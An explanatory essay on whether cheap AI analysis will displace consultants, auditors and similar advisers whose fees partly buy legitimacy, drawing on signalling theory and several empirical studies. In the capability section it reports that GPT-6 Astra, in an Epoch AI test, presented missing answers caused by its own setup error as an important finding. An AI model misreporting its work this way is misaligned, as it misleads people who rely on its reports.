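# Will AI displace professions whose value lies in legitimacy rather than analysis?

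## What clients buy besides analysis

Companies, investors and governments often pay outside professionals to study a decision or a set of figures and put their name to a conclusion. Five professions do much of this work. Strategy consultants, such as McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, advise the boards and senior managers of large organisations. These clients rely on the advice, as do the owners, lenders and employees affected by the outcome. Auditors check a company's accounts; the company pays them, and its shareholders and lenders rely on their opinion. Proxy advisers tell institutional investors, such as pension funds, how to vote their shares at company meetings; the investors both pay for the advice and rely on it. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts; the borrower usually pays, and the people who buy its bonds rely on the grade. Investment banks write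 fairness opinions, short letters stating that the price in a merger or takeover is fair to shareholders in financial terms. The board of a company in the deal hires the bank, and the directors, the shareholders and sometimes a court rely on the letter.

Auditors, rating agencies and fairness-opinion banks usually take their fee from the party whose accounts, credit or deal they assess. Their opinion is useful to that party largely because other people believe it. This complicates any forecast of what AI will do to these professions. AI systems can increasingly do analysis, which means gathering information, working out what it implies and writing it up. Legitimacy is the belief of the people affected that someone made a decision or statement properly and that it deserves acceptance. The quality of an analysis does not determine its legitimacy.

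Scholars of consulting noticed that clients buy more than analysis well before AI made the issue pressing. *The Economics and Sociology of Management Consulting* (Armbrüster, 2006) draws on signalling theory and the sociology of institutions to explain why the industry exists. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) lists three main views of consulting, one of which is that it legitimises decisions managers have already made.

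### Six things a fee can buy

Suppose a manufacturer's board is inclined to close a factory. It commissions a report from a consulting firm, which recommends closure, and the board goes ahead. The board may have paid for as many as six things.

One is analysis. The consultants compare the factory's costs with those of the company's other plants, estimate the cost of severance and site cleanup, and work out how much closure would save. The directors then know whether closing the factory would save money, if they didn't already.

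Outside validation is an independent party's endorsement of a decision the client has made or is inclined to make. For example, directors who are already leaning towards closing a plant learn little when an outside adviser endorses the closure. But the endorsement makes lenders and plant managers who might have attributed the closure to a boardroom whim more willing to go along with it.

A signal is an action that reveals hidden quality because it is harder or riskier for those who lack that quality. A company with sound figures loses little by letting a demanding outside firm go through its books, while a company with something to hide risks exposure. Lenders can therefore learn something from the board's decision to hire such a firm, even before reading its report, whereas validation depends on what the consultants conclude.

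Blame absorption means that the adviser takes some of the criticism or punishment that would otherwise fall on the decision-maker. When the union and the local newspaper attack the closure, they direct some of their anger at the consultants. This can happen even if nobody finds the report convincing.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and an adviser who accepts that duty sells the client liability cover. If the consultants carelessly left the clean-up bill out of their estimate, the company may be able to recover part of its loss from them or their insurer, up to any limit set in the contract. Liability often doesn't coincide with public blame, since newspapers can harshly criticize a firm that owes no damages, and a firm can settle a large claim without publicity.

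The last component is legal compliance, which includes legal cover and legal mandates. Legal cover protects a decision-maker in court or before a regulator because they relied on an outside adviser. If shareholders sue the directors over the closure, the directors can show that they took qualified advice. This helps the directors avoid paying, whereas liability cover gives the company someone to collect from. A legal mandate requires the client to use an outside professional or get one to sign. A board can generally close a factory without commissioning a strategy report, but a company listed on a stock exchange needs an auditor's opinion on the annual accounts that include the closure costs.

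A rough way to separate analysis from the rest is to ask what the board would still have paid for if it had already known the right answer. It would have had no use for the analysis, but it might have wanted everything else just as much.

### An invented fee of 1,000,000 dollars

Suppose the board paid 1,000,000 dollars for the factory report. All the figures here are invented. Of that total, 400,000 dollars was for the analysis, 200,000 for outside validation, 100,000 for the signal, 150,000 for blame absorption, 50,000 for liability cover and 100,000 for legal cover. Suppose also that the analysis costs the consultants the full 400,000 to produce, mostly in salaries.

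If the cost of analysis falls by 90 percent, to 40,000 dollars, nothing else changes, and the consultants pass on the whole saving, the fee drops by 36 percent, to 640,000 dollars. In general, the fee falls by nine-tenths of the part that covered analysis. The new fee would be 280,000 dollars if analysis had made up 80 percent of the original fee, and 910,000 dollars if it had made up 10 percent.

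Much therefore depends on what share of the fee pays for endorsement and for taking the blame, and the client can't see that share on an invoice. Bijnens and colleagues note that strategy consultants usually bill by the hour, so both are charged as hours of work, like everything else.

Whether the consultants pass the saving on depends on whether clients can buy the components separately and how many firms could supply them.

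| | Board's total cost | Consultants' fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fall in cost | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Components sold separately; board does its own analysis | 640,000 | 600,000 |
| Components sold only together; several acceptable firms compete | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Components sold only together; one acceptable firm | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the board can buy the components separately, its own staff can do the analysis with AI for 40,000 dollars, and it can pay the consultants 600,000 for the rest. If it has to buy the whole package, perhaps because lenders ignore an endorsement from a firm that did not do the work itself, rival firms will bid the price down to 640,000. But if the lenders trust only one firm's name, that firm has no reason to charge less than the 1,000,000 dollars the board was already willing to pay for the same package, and it keeps the 360,000 it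 saves on the analysis.

The assumption that nothing else changes is a strong one. Lenders may have taken the report seriously partly because it took months of expensive work. If any company can produce a similar document in an afternoon, the 600,000 dollars paid for the other components could shrink as well. It could also grow, because the name of a firm with something to lose might be worth more once plausible reports are everywhere.

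### What AI can do in professional work

A 90 percent fall in cost is realistic for short, well-defined tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, October 2026) reports a test in which 12 junior accountants attempted simplified accounting tasks and averaged about 37 percent. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes, at about a tenth of the cost. A financial analyst's tasks are harder to specify, and the best models are cheap but not reliable at them. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of such research tasks, with 69 percent accuracy at a cost of 4.83 dollars a task.

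Whole projects are a harder test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on real freelance commissions. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. In October 2025 the best system met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By the middle of 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which helped build the index. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, against about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The commissions include product design, animation, architecture, data analysis and web applications, so the index is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how well it would write a report on a factory.

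A benchmark from Mercor, a company that licenses expert-written tasks for AI training, is closer to the advisory trades. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had consultants, bankers and lawyers write 480 tasks of the kind they do at work, most of which would take an experienced professional an hour or two. In January 2026 the best model completed 24.0 percent of the tasks in full, and the best score on the consulting tasks was 22.7 percent. Counting partly finished work, the top model met an average of 39.5 percent of the grading criteria. By late September the leading model in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scored 75.5 percent. That score is also an average share of criteria met, which Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives as the main measure for ranking models, so it should be compared with the 39.5 percent, not the 24.0 percent. Even that comparison is loose,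 because Mercor (2026) had audited the tasks again and introduced a new automated grader in the meantime. The improvement is large, but its exact size can't be calculated from these two scores.

An AI can meet most of the criteria for a task and still leave work for a person. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's working week and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65 percent of the standards on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had handed it in. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work in, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about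 the models, which would have misled a reader who trusted the write-up. Epoch did drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models, and none met the employee standard.

For the factory report, the fall from $400,000 to $40,000 is believable for many of the separate calculations and drafts, but less so for the analysis as a whole. Someone who understands the business still has to find the mistakes, and that checking is part of the analysis. It is hard to say how long this will stay true, given how far the scores moved within a single year.

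### Four meanings of "displace"

People who ask whether AI will displace consultants or auditors may mean lower fees, fewer staff, fewer firms, or the end of the service.

Fees and staff numbers need not fall together. In the invented case where lenders trust only one consulting firm, the fee stays at 1,000,000 dollars, but staff numbers fall because most of the people whose salaries made up the 400,000 dollars of analysis have lost that work. Where several firms compete, fees fall too, but lower fees may bring in clients who previously couldn't afford a report, and the firms might then need as many people as before.

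The number of firms depends on what clients will still pay for. If they mainly want a well-known name and a balance sheet large enough to pay a claim, small firms that used to win business on the quality of their analysis will struggle, even if total spending holds up. The service ends only when clients stop buying it from anyone. A legal mandate can prevent that however cheap the analysis becomes, so auditing could continue with a tenth of its present staff. A legislature could also abolish a mandated service by repealing the rule, even without AI.

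Two opposing answers dominate the debate. One is that cheap analysis will shrink these markets, because clients were mostly paying for analysis and few will pay the old price for what remains. The other is that accountability keeps humans employed, because clients, courts and the public want an identifiable person who has to explain the decision and can be penalized for it, and an AI system cannot fill that role.

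## Outside validation: do consultants lend legitimacy or raise productivity?

Both answers depend on what clients were paying for. People disagree about whether companies hire strategy consultants mainly to learn something or to have a respected outsider endorse a plan they already have. Consulting firms rarely disclose their clients, so for a long time the debate relied on theory and anecdote.

### Why organisations hire advisers that others respect

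Sociologists explain the demand for endorsement with institutional theory, which is usually traced to articles by John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) and by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983). Managers often can't tell whether a practice works. A company that reorganises its divisions, for example, never finds out how it would have done otherwise. As Armbrüster summarises the theory, managers therefore go by what they and the people around them believe to be efficient. An organisation that adopts accepted practices gains legitimacy whether or not those practices improve its results.

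DiMaggio and Powell used this idea to explain why organisations in the same line of work come to resemble each other. Regulators force some of the resemblance, and shared professional norms produce more of it. The rest comes from managers who are unsure what to do and copy organisations that seem successful. Consultants speed this up by carrying practices from one client to the next. Armbrüster reports that DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 article grew out of their observation that McKinsey's advice was making public and private organisations more alike.

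Hiring a consultant can itself be an accepted practice. If comparable companies all bring in a well-known firm before they close a plant, a board that doesn't do so looks careless. McKenna's history of the industry, *The World's Newest Profession* (2006), is often cited on this role. *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) cites it for the view that consultants legitimise clients' decisions because other people see the consultants as independent and credible.

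Armbrüster thinks the theory does a poor job of explaining the behavior of people who know what they are doing. An experienced finance director may privately think a consultant's report adds nothing but commission one anyway because the company's lenders expect it. Her purchase is calculated, and a theory about the influence of norms does little to explain how much she will pay.

Institutional theory doesn't require the adviser who validates a decision to be human. Lenders, regulators and competitors judge whether a company decided properly by convention, and conventions change. A board could one day look careless for closing a plant without an AI review, and that expectation might spread quickly through imitation once a few admired companies had adopted it. Until then, an AI report identical to a consultant's could still fail to validate a decision, because too few outsiders would accept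 an AI review as a proper way to decide.

### Prestige as a way to break a deadlock

The economist Robin Hanson has a more political explanation, which the blog Marginal Revolution reposted as *Robin Hanson's theory of young consultants* (2012). He asked why companies pay so much for advice from recent graduates who have studied an industry for only a few months. He guesses that many companies have large, obvious problems, and that plenty of insiders know both the problems and some workable solutions. Senior people block the solutions because they would lose status if the company adopted them. The chief executive often knows what needs doing but can't overcome this group alone. When a prestigious outside firm backs the chief executive, the group finds it much harder to keep resisting. In *Status Bid Coalitions*, Hanson adds that a plan which questions a company's basic assumptions is easy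 to ridicule, and that high-status support protects it.

Hanson argues that for this to work, the consultants need prestige, the intelligence to judge competing arguments, and few ties that would invite a charge of bias. Graduates of elite universities offer all three at a fairly low cost. He accepts that companies could get the information in a consultant's report elsewhere for less money.

If Hanson is right that companies hire prestigious consulting firms to overcome opposition to their plans, free analysis should change fees very little, because companies were already paying far more than the information cost. They would keep hiring these firms for plans with powerful opponents, but not for plans that nobody minds. The teams that produce the reports could shrink, but the firms would still have a reason to recruit from elite universities, since in his view the graduates help make the advice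 hard to resist.

Free analysis could make deadlock more common. A reader of *Status Bid Coalitions* asked what stops the chief executive's opponents from hiring their own consultants. The main obstacle is presumably money, since the chief executive controls the budget. With AI, the head of sales and the head of manufacturing can each produce a polished report overnight, and the two reports will probably disagree. The company then needs someone whose opinion both sides will accept, and may pay more for that opinion than before.

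Another economist, Tyler Cowen, explains the same fees in a way that implies the opposite forecast. As National Review describes his argument, consulting lets clever young people add value without years of apprenticeship, because general intelligence becomes more useful as everyone else specialises. Part of the consultant's job is to ask a specialist whether he has thought about what he is doing, which an AI system can do for a few cents. Neither Cowen nor Hanson offered data, but if Cowen is right, cheap AI undercuts the product that consultants sell, whereas if Hanson is right, it undercuts a part that clients never valued much.

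### What happened to Belgian companies that hired consultants

Bijnens and two colleagues were the first to study the question across a whole economy. Every Belgian business that charges value-added tax (VAT) must tell the tax authority each year how much it sold to each business customer, and it faces a penalty for mistakes. The economists used these filings from 2002 to 2023 to trace the Belgian clients of the ten largest specialist strategy consultancies. They left out the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) because most of those firms' income comes from audit, tax and similar work, which the filings do not separate from strategy advice. They also left out clients that were banks, government bodies or majority state-owned companies.

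The median client has about 90 full-time employees, while the median company that never hired any of the ten has between two and three. When productivity is measured as output relative to all inputs, not only labour, both very productive and very unproductive companies hire consultants more often than those in the middle.

The median client spends about 328,000 euros on strategy consulting in a year when it buys any. The paper's introduction gives 245,000 euros as the median and 328,000 as the mean, but a later section reverses them. That section also reports the natural logarithms, 12.7 for the median and 12.4 for the mean. Since e to the power 12.7 is about 328,000, that must be the median. The 245,000 appears to be a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back. A geometric mean is always below the ordinary average when amounts vary, so multiplying 245,000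 by the number of clients would understate total spending.

To estimate the effect of consultants, Bijnens and colleagues looked for companies whose spending on them rose suddenly. A company has a "consulting event" in the first year in which it pays the ten consultancies at least 50,000 euros and at least three times its average over the previous three years. They found 313 such companies and could follow 296 of them for four years before and after the event. Average spending jumped to about 600,000 euros in the year of the event, or 3 percent of the wage bill. A year later, fewer than 40 percent of the companies were still buying consulting services.

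The comparison group consists of companies that never hired any of the ten. Within each sector and event year, a statistical procedure weighted these companies so that their average moved in parallel with the clients' average during the four years before the event. The estimated effect is any gap that opened afterwards. For example, if wages rose by 5 percent at the clients and 2 percent in the comparison group, the estimate would be 3 percent.

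| Outcome, averaged over the event year and the next four | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Value added per worker | up 3.6 percent |
| Revenue per worker | up 5.8 percent |
| Average wage | up 2.7 percent |
| Number of employees | down about 2.5 percent, not statistically significant |
| Total revenue and value added | up about 1 percent, not statistically significant |
| Labour's share of income | no clear change |
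| Dismissals | small rise |
| Profitability | no clear change |

Value added is a company's sales minus the cost of the goods and services it bought in, and the paper's summary uses value added per worker as its measure of labour productivity. The estimate of 3.6 percent has a standard error of 1.8, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 7 percent. The gains were larger at clients that started out smaller and less productive. The companies also used fewer hours of agency labour and did not close more of their sites. Part of the wage rise may come from changes in staff, since average pay goes up if a company dismisses low-paid workers or hires better-paid ones. Princeton SPIA's *A First Look at the Value of Consultants* (2025), a summary from the university where one of the three researchers works, lists "hiring more managers" among the changes, but the paper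 reports only that the share of managers, if anything, rose.

Bijnens and colleagues warn that these figures may partly reflect which companies choose to hire consultants, and when. For example, the owner of a sluggish company might appoint a new chief executive who then hires consultants. Productivity might have risen under her even without them. Researchers usually check whether clients and comparison companies followed the same path beforehand, but here the weighting makes their paths match, so the check can't reveal a problem. The records also don't include who inside a company decided to hire the consultants, or why.

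### Why productivity gains fit both accounts

In June and July 2025, Bijnens and colleagues also asked 70 academics who study management and productivity, and 37 current or former consultants, how far they agreed with several statements about what consultants do.

| Statement | Academics who agreed | Consultants who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultants improve productivity and help companies grow | 51 percent | 79 percent |
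| Consultants mainly legitimise tough decisions that managers want to take anyway | 64 percent | 52 percent |
| Consultants cut costs and shift income from workers to managers and shareholders | 45 percent | 10 percent |

Consultants have an obvious interest in agreeing with the first statement, so it is more telling that about half of them accepted the second, which is less flattering. Some respondents evidently saw no contradiction between the two. Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least 31 percent of consultants (79 + 52 − 100) and 15 percent of academics must have agreed both that consultants raise productivity and that they mainly legitimise existing choices.

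A rise in productivity after a company hires consultants does not show whether they supplied new ideas or legitimacy. Imagine two companies that each merge two production lines and raise output per worker by 4 percent. At the first, nobody had thought of merging the lines until the consultants suggested it. At the second, the engineers had proposed it three years earlier, but two senior managers blocked it until the consultants' report made further obstruction embarrassing. The second company would not have made the gain without the consultants, even though they contributed no new ideas. The tax records of both companies would show a large consulting bill followed by a rise in productivity. Hanson's theory also predicts that productivity will rise, because he thinks the blocked plans are good ones.

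The Belgian results count against the idea that consultants mostly help managers and owners take income from workers, since wages rose and labour's share of income did not fall. They also count against a cynical version of the legitimacy view, in which consultants merely endorse what the company would have done anyway, in the same way and at the same time, because hiring them would then change nothing. But Bijnens and colleagues accept that validation may get a plan through that would otherwise have failed, or reduce the conflict it causes. In their July 2025 summary, they described their findings as "validating" the productivity view, but in the August version they changed this to "more consistent with" it, which is easier to defend.

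Randomised trials elsewhere give some support to the idea that consultants teach companies things. Bloom and colleagues (2013) found that consulting raised productivity by 17 percent in Indian manufacturing plants, and Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018) found a gain of about 27 percent in Mexico. A lottery decided which firms got the help, so the gains can't be explained by executives bringing in allies when it suited them. Bijnens and colleagues suggest that Belgian companies gained less because they were already better managed and had fewer easy improvements left to make. If so, knowledge would be a smaller part of what consultants provide in rich countries, and more of the remaining gain could come from validation. That last step is a guess, because the trials and the Belgian study used different methods and measured somewhat different things.

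Internal documents would do more to separate the two accounts than further data on productivity. If board papers from before the contract already contain what the consultants later recommended, the consultants did not supply the idea. Researchers could then collect similar plans from companies that hired nobody and see how many went ahead. Companies that tried to hire a consultancy and were turned away would make an especially useful comparison, because the reason is often a conflict of interest, typically that the consultancy already works for a competitor, which has little to do with the company's own prospects. Rejected companies lacked validation if they tend to shelve plans they had already drawn up, and knowledge if they never come up with the plans. However, the consultancies hold the records of rejected clients, and Bijnens and colleagues say that researchers have no systematic way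 to get them. Rejected companies can also go to another consultancy, which would weaken the comparison.

An experiment could test validation more directly by changing only the name on a report. Managers at a large company would all read the same reorganisation plan, but half would be told it came from a famous consultancy and half that it came from the company's own planning department. Any difference in their willingness to go along with the plan would be due to the name. Some of that difference might come from the belief that famous firms do better analysis, so the researchers would also have to ask the managers how accurate they thought the figures were.

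AI will soon provide another test, because companies differ in how quickly they learn to do analysis with it. If clients were paying for knowledge, the fast learners should cut their spending on consultants for every kind of decision. If they were paying for validation, the fast learners should cut it for routine questions but maintain it for closures, mergers and other decisions that people inside the company will fight.

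### English hospitals and their consultants

Evidence from the public sector is less favourable to consultants. Sturdy and colleagues studied English acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals, from 2009/10 to 2012/13. Their sample had between 120 and 128 trusts, each spending an average of about 1.2 million pounds a year on consultants. Trusts that spent more in one year tended to spend more the next, after the researchers adjusted for size, activity, location and other differences. Higher spending also went with higher costs relative to other trusts. Among trusts that made heavy use of outsourcing and of a particular structure for private finance contracts, every 550,000 pounds spent on consultants went with a score about 1 percent worse on the health service's cost index.

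Sturdy and colleagues interpret the repeated spending as inflated demand. In their view, consultants relieve managers' uncertainty for a while, but it returns after they leave, and the managers hire them again. A trust may also need outside help every year because it has a long building programme or a chronic deficit. The researchers found no significant link between a trust's inefficiency and its later spending on consultants, which makes it less likely that poor performance was driving the spending, but they say their results do not prove cause and effect. They also had no measure of legitimacy, so we cannot tell from the study whether doctors, patients or ministers accepted any decision more readily because consultants had backed it.

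The Belgian gains and the English losses come from studies that hardly overlap. The Belgian study excluded the public sector and followed companies after their first large consulting engagement, which was usually brief. The English study counted all consulting spending, year after year, and measured costs instead of output per worker. Validation could reconcile the results, since an endorsement helps managers push through whatever plan they already favour, whether good or bad. A company facing competitors has more reason to avoid bad plans than a hospital with a guaranteed stream of patients. Nobody has tested this explanation, and one weakness is that it would fit almost any pattern of results.

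In *Beyond hollowing out*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2023) studied who inside the hospitals wants consultants, following about 125 trusts from 2008/09 to 2013/14. They were partly testing the common complaint that governments use consultants to replace their own managers. They found no sign that spending on consultants led to fewer managers later. Trusts with more managers relative to other staff spent more on consultants, although this estimate is only weakly significant in their main model. If consultants mainly filled gaps in management, we would expect the reverse. The researchers suggest that managers use consultants to strengthen their own position, especially against senior doctors. This fits Hanson's story well, but they inferred the motive from the spending pattern rather than observing it.

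Their other main result is in the opposite direction. Some managers do work much like a consultant's, designing, planning and coordinating change rather than running a ward or department. Trusts where these managers made up a larger share of all managers spent less on outside consultants. In the main estimate, a one percentage point larger share, or roughly one extra such manager at an average trust, was associated with about 4 percent less spending.

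The saving from employing internal planners suggests that part of the consulting fee paid for analysis, since an insider can't supply an outsider's stamp of approval. A trust with capable AI tools might therefore cut its consulting budget in the same way. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues also discuss the possibility that internal planners see outside consultants as rivals and use their position to keep them out. If so, an AI tool would save much less, because it has no job to protect and would not lobby against a consultancy's contract. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether the planners did the work themselves or simply stopped others from buying it.

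### West Virginia University

The case of West Virginia University shows how an endorsement works and how it can fail. In summer 2023, news broke that the university was making deep cuts to its programmes, including ending the study of all languages other than English and closing its master's degree in public administration. Within days, it emerged that a consulting firm, rpk GROUP, had guided the process. Arthur (2025), in *Metamimesis*, reviewed the public contract, which was worth up to $875,000 for about six months of work, at rates of up to $500 an hour.

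Arthur argues that the university already employed people who could have done the job, since it had institutional research staff and taught accounting, data analytics and higher education administration. Building on DiMaggio and Powell, Arthur argues that universities hire consultants because other universities do. The consultants then recommend to each client what they recommended to the last one, citing the earlier clients as evidence. From outside, it looks as if universities are copying each other's cuts. Arthur calls this "metamimesis", meaning imitation that produces further imitation.

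Arthur gives a similar account of EAB, which sells research, software and advice to universities by subscription. Arthur's own institution paid about 30,000 dollars in its first year as a member, and the price would have passed 107,000 dollars by the 2024 fiscal year. In Arthur's view, much of the material was little better than the trade press, and the most likely reason for joining was that other institutions had joined. If so, free AI research summaries would not have led a member to leave, because members did not join for the information. However, the institution did stop subscribing in 2021, so imitation was not enough to keep it as a member.

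Arthur is a critic of the industry working from public documents, and the account doesn't show what West Virginia's administrators intended before they signed the contract. They may have wanted the firm to justify cuts they had already chosen, or the firm may have changed their minds. Arthur also notes that the university's finances may not have been healthy, so some cuts might have come anyway.

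The case does show that an endorsement can persuade one audience and backfire with another. Trustees or legislators may have found the cuts easier to accept because a specialist firm was involved. Critics like Arthur saw the firm's involvement as a further reason to distrust the cuts. Academics expect to see the evidence behind a claim and argue with it, so a consultant's authority does little to persuade them. Arthur also cites earlier research finding that consultants can reduce an institution's legitimacy among its own staff.

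### Could an AI report validate a decision?

An endorsement is only worth something if the endorser might have refused to give it. Human consultants only partly meet this condition, because the executive who hires them usually has a preferred answer and may hire them again if they give it. A commenter on Hanson's post claimed to have watched prestigious firms rewrite key parts of a report to suit the executive who hired them, while refusing to change much less important parts. The anecdote is anonymous, but the compromise it describes is plausible, since the firm has to please the client while still appearing objective to everyone else.

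The client operates the AI system it consults, which limits the system's independence. In one narrow sense, though, an AI could be more independent of the client than any consultant, because it has no career to advance and no partner hoping for a follow-on project. Its developer wants subscribers, but one customer's factory closure is too small to matter to a company with millions of users.

A client that writes the prompt for an AI system chooses the question and the documents. If it asks for the best way to close a plant, it will get a different report than if it asks for a comparison of closing the plant and keeping it open. It can leave out a memo in which engineers conclude that the plant would be profitable with a new furnace. It can also run the system many times and show people only the answer it likes, which makes the AI's endorsement less credible.

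Suppose an AI system recommends closing a plant 80 percent of the time when closure is the right decision and 30 percent of the time when it is the wrong one (the numbers are invented). The plant's manager, who thinks the chances are even, sees a report in favour of closure. If the board ran the system once and would have shown her the result either way, Bayes' rule puts the probability that closure is right at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 percent. Now suppose she sees the same report but suspects that the board ran the system ten times and would have shown her any favourable report it got. At least one of ten independent runs will almost certainly favour closure if closure is right, and the chance is still 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent, if it is wrong. Her estimate should rise only from 50 to about 51 percent, because she would almost certainly have seen a favourable report whether or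 not closure was right.

Clients can also shop around for a friendly consultant, but when each report costs 1,000,000 dollars and takes several months, no board will commission ten and hide the nine it dislikes. The high price of human analysis has protected the value of a consultant's endorsement, and cheap AI analysis removes that protection.

Disclosure could restore it. The board and the union could agree in advance on the question, the documents, the model and the number of runs, and publish all the results. Opponents could then repeat the analysis, or change an assumption they disagreed with and see whether the answer changed, which nobody can do with a team of consultants that has left. The plant's staff are unlikely to take the board's word that the documents were complete and that it had not tried out the question beforehand, so somebody else would have to confirm both. There may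 therefore still be paid work for a trusted outsider, but it would consist of supervising the procedure, which takes far fewer people than writing the report.

Without such a procedure, the people affected may not even know what went into a recommendation. Arthur describes software from EAB that predicts which students are likely to succeed and suggests that those at high risk change their field of study. At some universities the software has used race as an important predictor, which the universities did not necessarily know because the algorithm is proprietary. A student whose adviser passed on such a suggestion could not have challenged the reasoning behind it.

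People may also reject a machine's endorsement, however carefully the board and union obtained it. A plant manager might trust an AI system's cost estimates completely and still think a computer's recommendation is no basis for dismissing 300 people. Another manager might prefer the AI's recommendation to that of a 25-year-old consultant who has spent only six weeks at the plant.

In a good experiment on this, researchers would give employees the same closure plan and randomly vary who had endorsed it: only the board, a famous consultancy, an AI system run by the board alone, or an AI system run under rules the union had agreed to. They would ask separately whether the figures were right and whether the decision was fair and properly made, because only the second question measures legitimacy. The board-only version is essential because an AI report that persuaded fewer people than McKinsey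 would still be worth having if it persuaded more than the board could alone. The researchers would also need to test a plan that benefits employees, such as an expansion, since people about to lose their jobs may object to any procedure that leads to a closure.

Questionnaire answers would provide only limited evidence on Hanson's theory, because the people who matter most to it are a few senior managers with something to lose. They know the business better than the average employee, they can delay a plan for months without openly opposing it, and they can now respond to the board's AI report with one of their own.

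## Hiring an adviser as a signal

Hiring an adviser can itself be a signal, whatever the adviser concludes. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal is informative.

His example concerns employers who can't tell good workers from poor ones. A poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good one is worth 2. A unit of education costs a poor worker 1 and a good worker 0.5, counting time and strain as well as money, and it makes neither of them more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting enough education to earn the extra 1 would cost a poor worker 1.5 and a good worker 0.75, so only good workers enrol, and employers find that their educated recruits are the good ones. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups. If employers asked for less than 1,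 everybody would study, and if they asked for more than 2, nobody would.

A signal distinguishes high-quality senders from low-quality ones only if it costs the low-quality ones more and the reward for sending it lies between the two costs. The economist Peter Klein (2011) suggested in *Why Do Firms Hire Management Consultants?* that hiring an expensive consultancy might meet this test, because strong companies can afford one and weak companies can't. But both pay the same fee, so the fee alone separates them only if the weak company has more trouble finding the money.

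Two other costs are more likely to make hiring an adviser a credible signal. The first is the effort of producing a convincing analysis, which is greater when the facts are against the company. The second is the future income the adviser would lose if people caught it endorsing something false (its "reputational bond"). An adviser with a lot to lose will turn down a company it would have to lie for. Spence noted that signalling costs can serve the same purpose as a reputation. Job seekers are in the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honest signalling, so employers have to rely on the cost of the signal instead.

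### When anyone can produce a polished report

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would save $1,000,000 in interest if it convinced its lenders that its finances were sound. A sound company can document its position for $600,000. An unsound one would spend $1,400,000, because it has to build forecasts around awkward facts and keep everything consistent. Now suppose AI cuts both costs by 90 percent.

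| | Sound company | Unsound company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a convincing report before AI | 600,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Net gain from producing it | 400,000 | −400,000 |
| Cost after AI | 60,000 | 140,000 |
| Net gain, if lenders still believe it | 940,000 | 860,000 |

Before AI, only the sound company produces a report. With AI, a report still costs the unsound company more than twice what it costs the sound one, but both costs are far below the reward, so both companies produce one. If half of all borrowers are sound, a lender who reads a polished report should put the chance that the borrower is sound at 50 percent, the same as before she read it. Once lenders realise this, they will stop cutting the interest rate for a report. They may still expect one, because a company without one would look odd.

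Lenders could respond by asking for ten times as much analysis, which would bring the costs back to 600,000 and 1,400,000 dollars. That works only while some part of the analysis remains expensive. If AI can supply any amount of detail for almost nothing, lenders will not be able to tell the two companies apart, however much analysis they require.

Sound companies might be no worse off if hiring an adviser stopped working as a signal. In Spence's example, both good and poor workers are better off when nobody can signal. If half the workers are good, employers then pay everyone the average, 1.5. When employers instead require 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, good workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them with 1.25, and poor workers get 1.

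### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post small jobs, and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of 30 to 250 dollars, and the 2.7 million applications they attracted. They had a language model score how closely each proposal responded to the job description, and lowered the scores of proposals copied almost word for word from an earlier one. They also used click records to measure the time between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

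In that period, workers who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals, and hired workers with better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. An increase of one standard deviation in a proposal's tailoring score improved the worker's chance of being hired by as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase was worth only $14.85, and well-tailored proposals no longer predicted five-star work.

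Proposals' scores varied more than before, but the differences now revealed little about the worker. Proposals written with the site's own AI writing tool scored more than twice the old average, and among these, the ones workers had spent longest on tended to score lower.

Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed the written signal entirely. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fell by 5 percent. Employers were about as well off, because they hired less able workers but paid them less, and the total gain to both sides fell by 1 percent. Real employers still relied on proposals to some extent, so the simulation describes a more extreme change than the one in the data.

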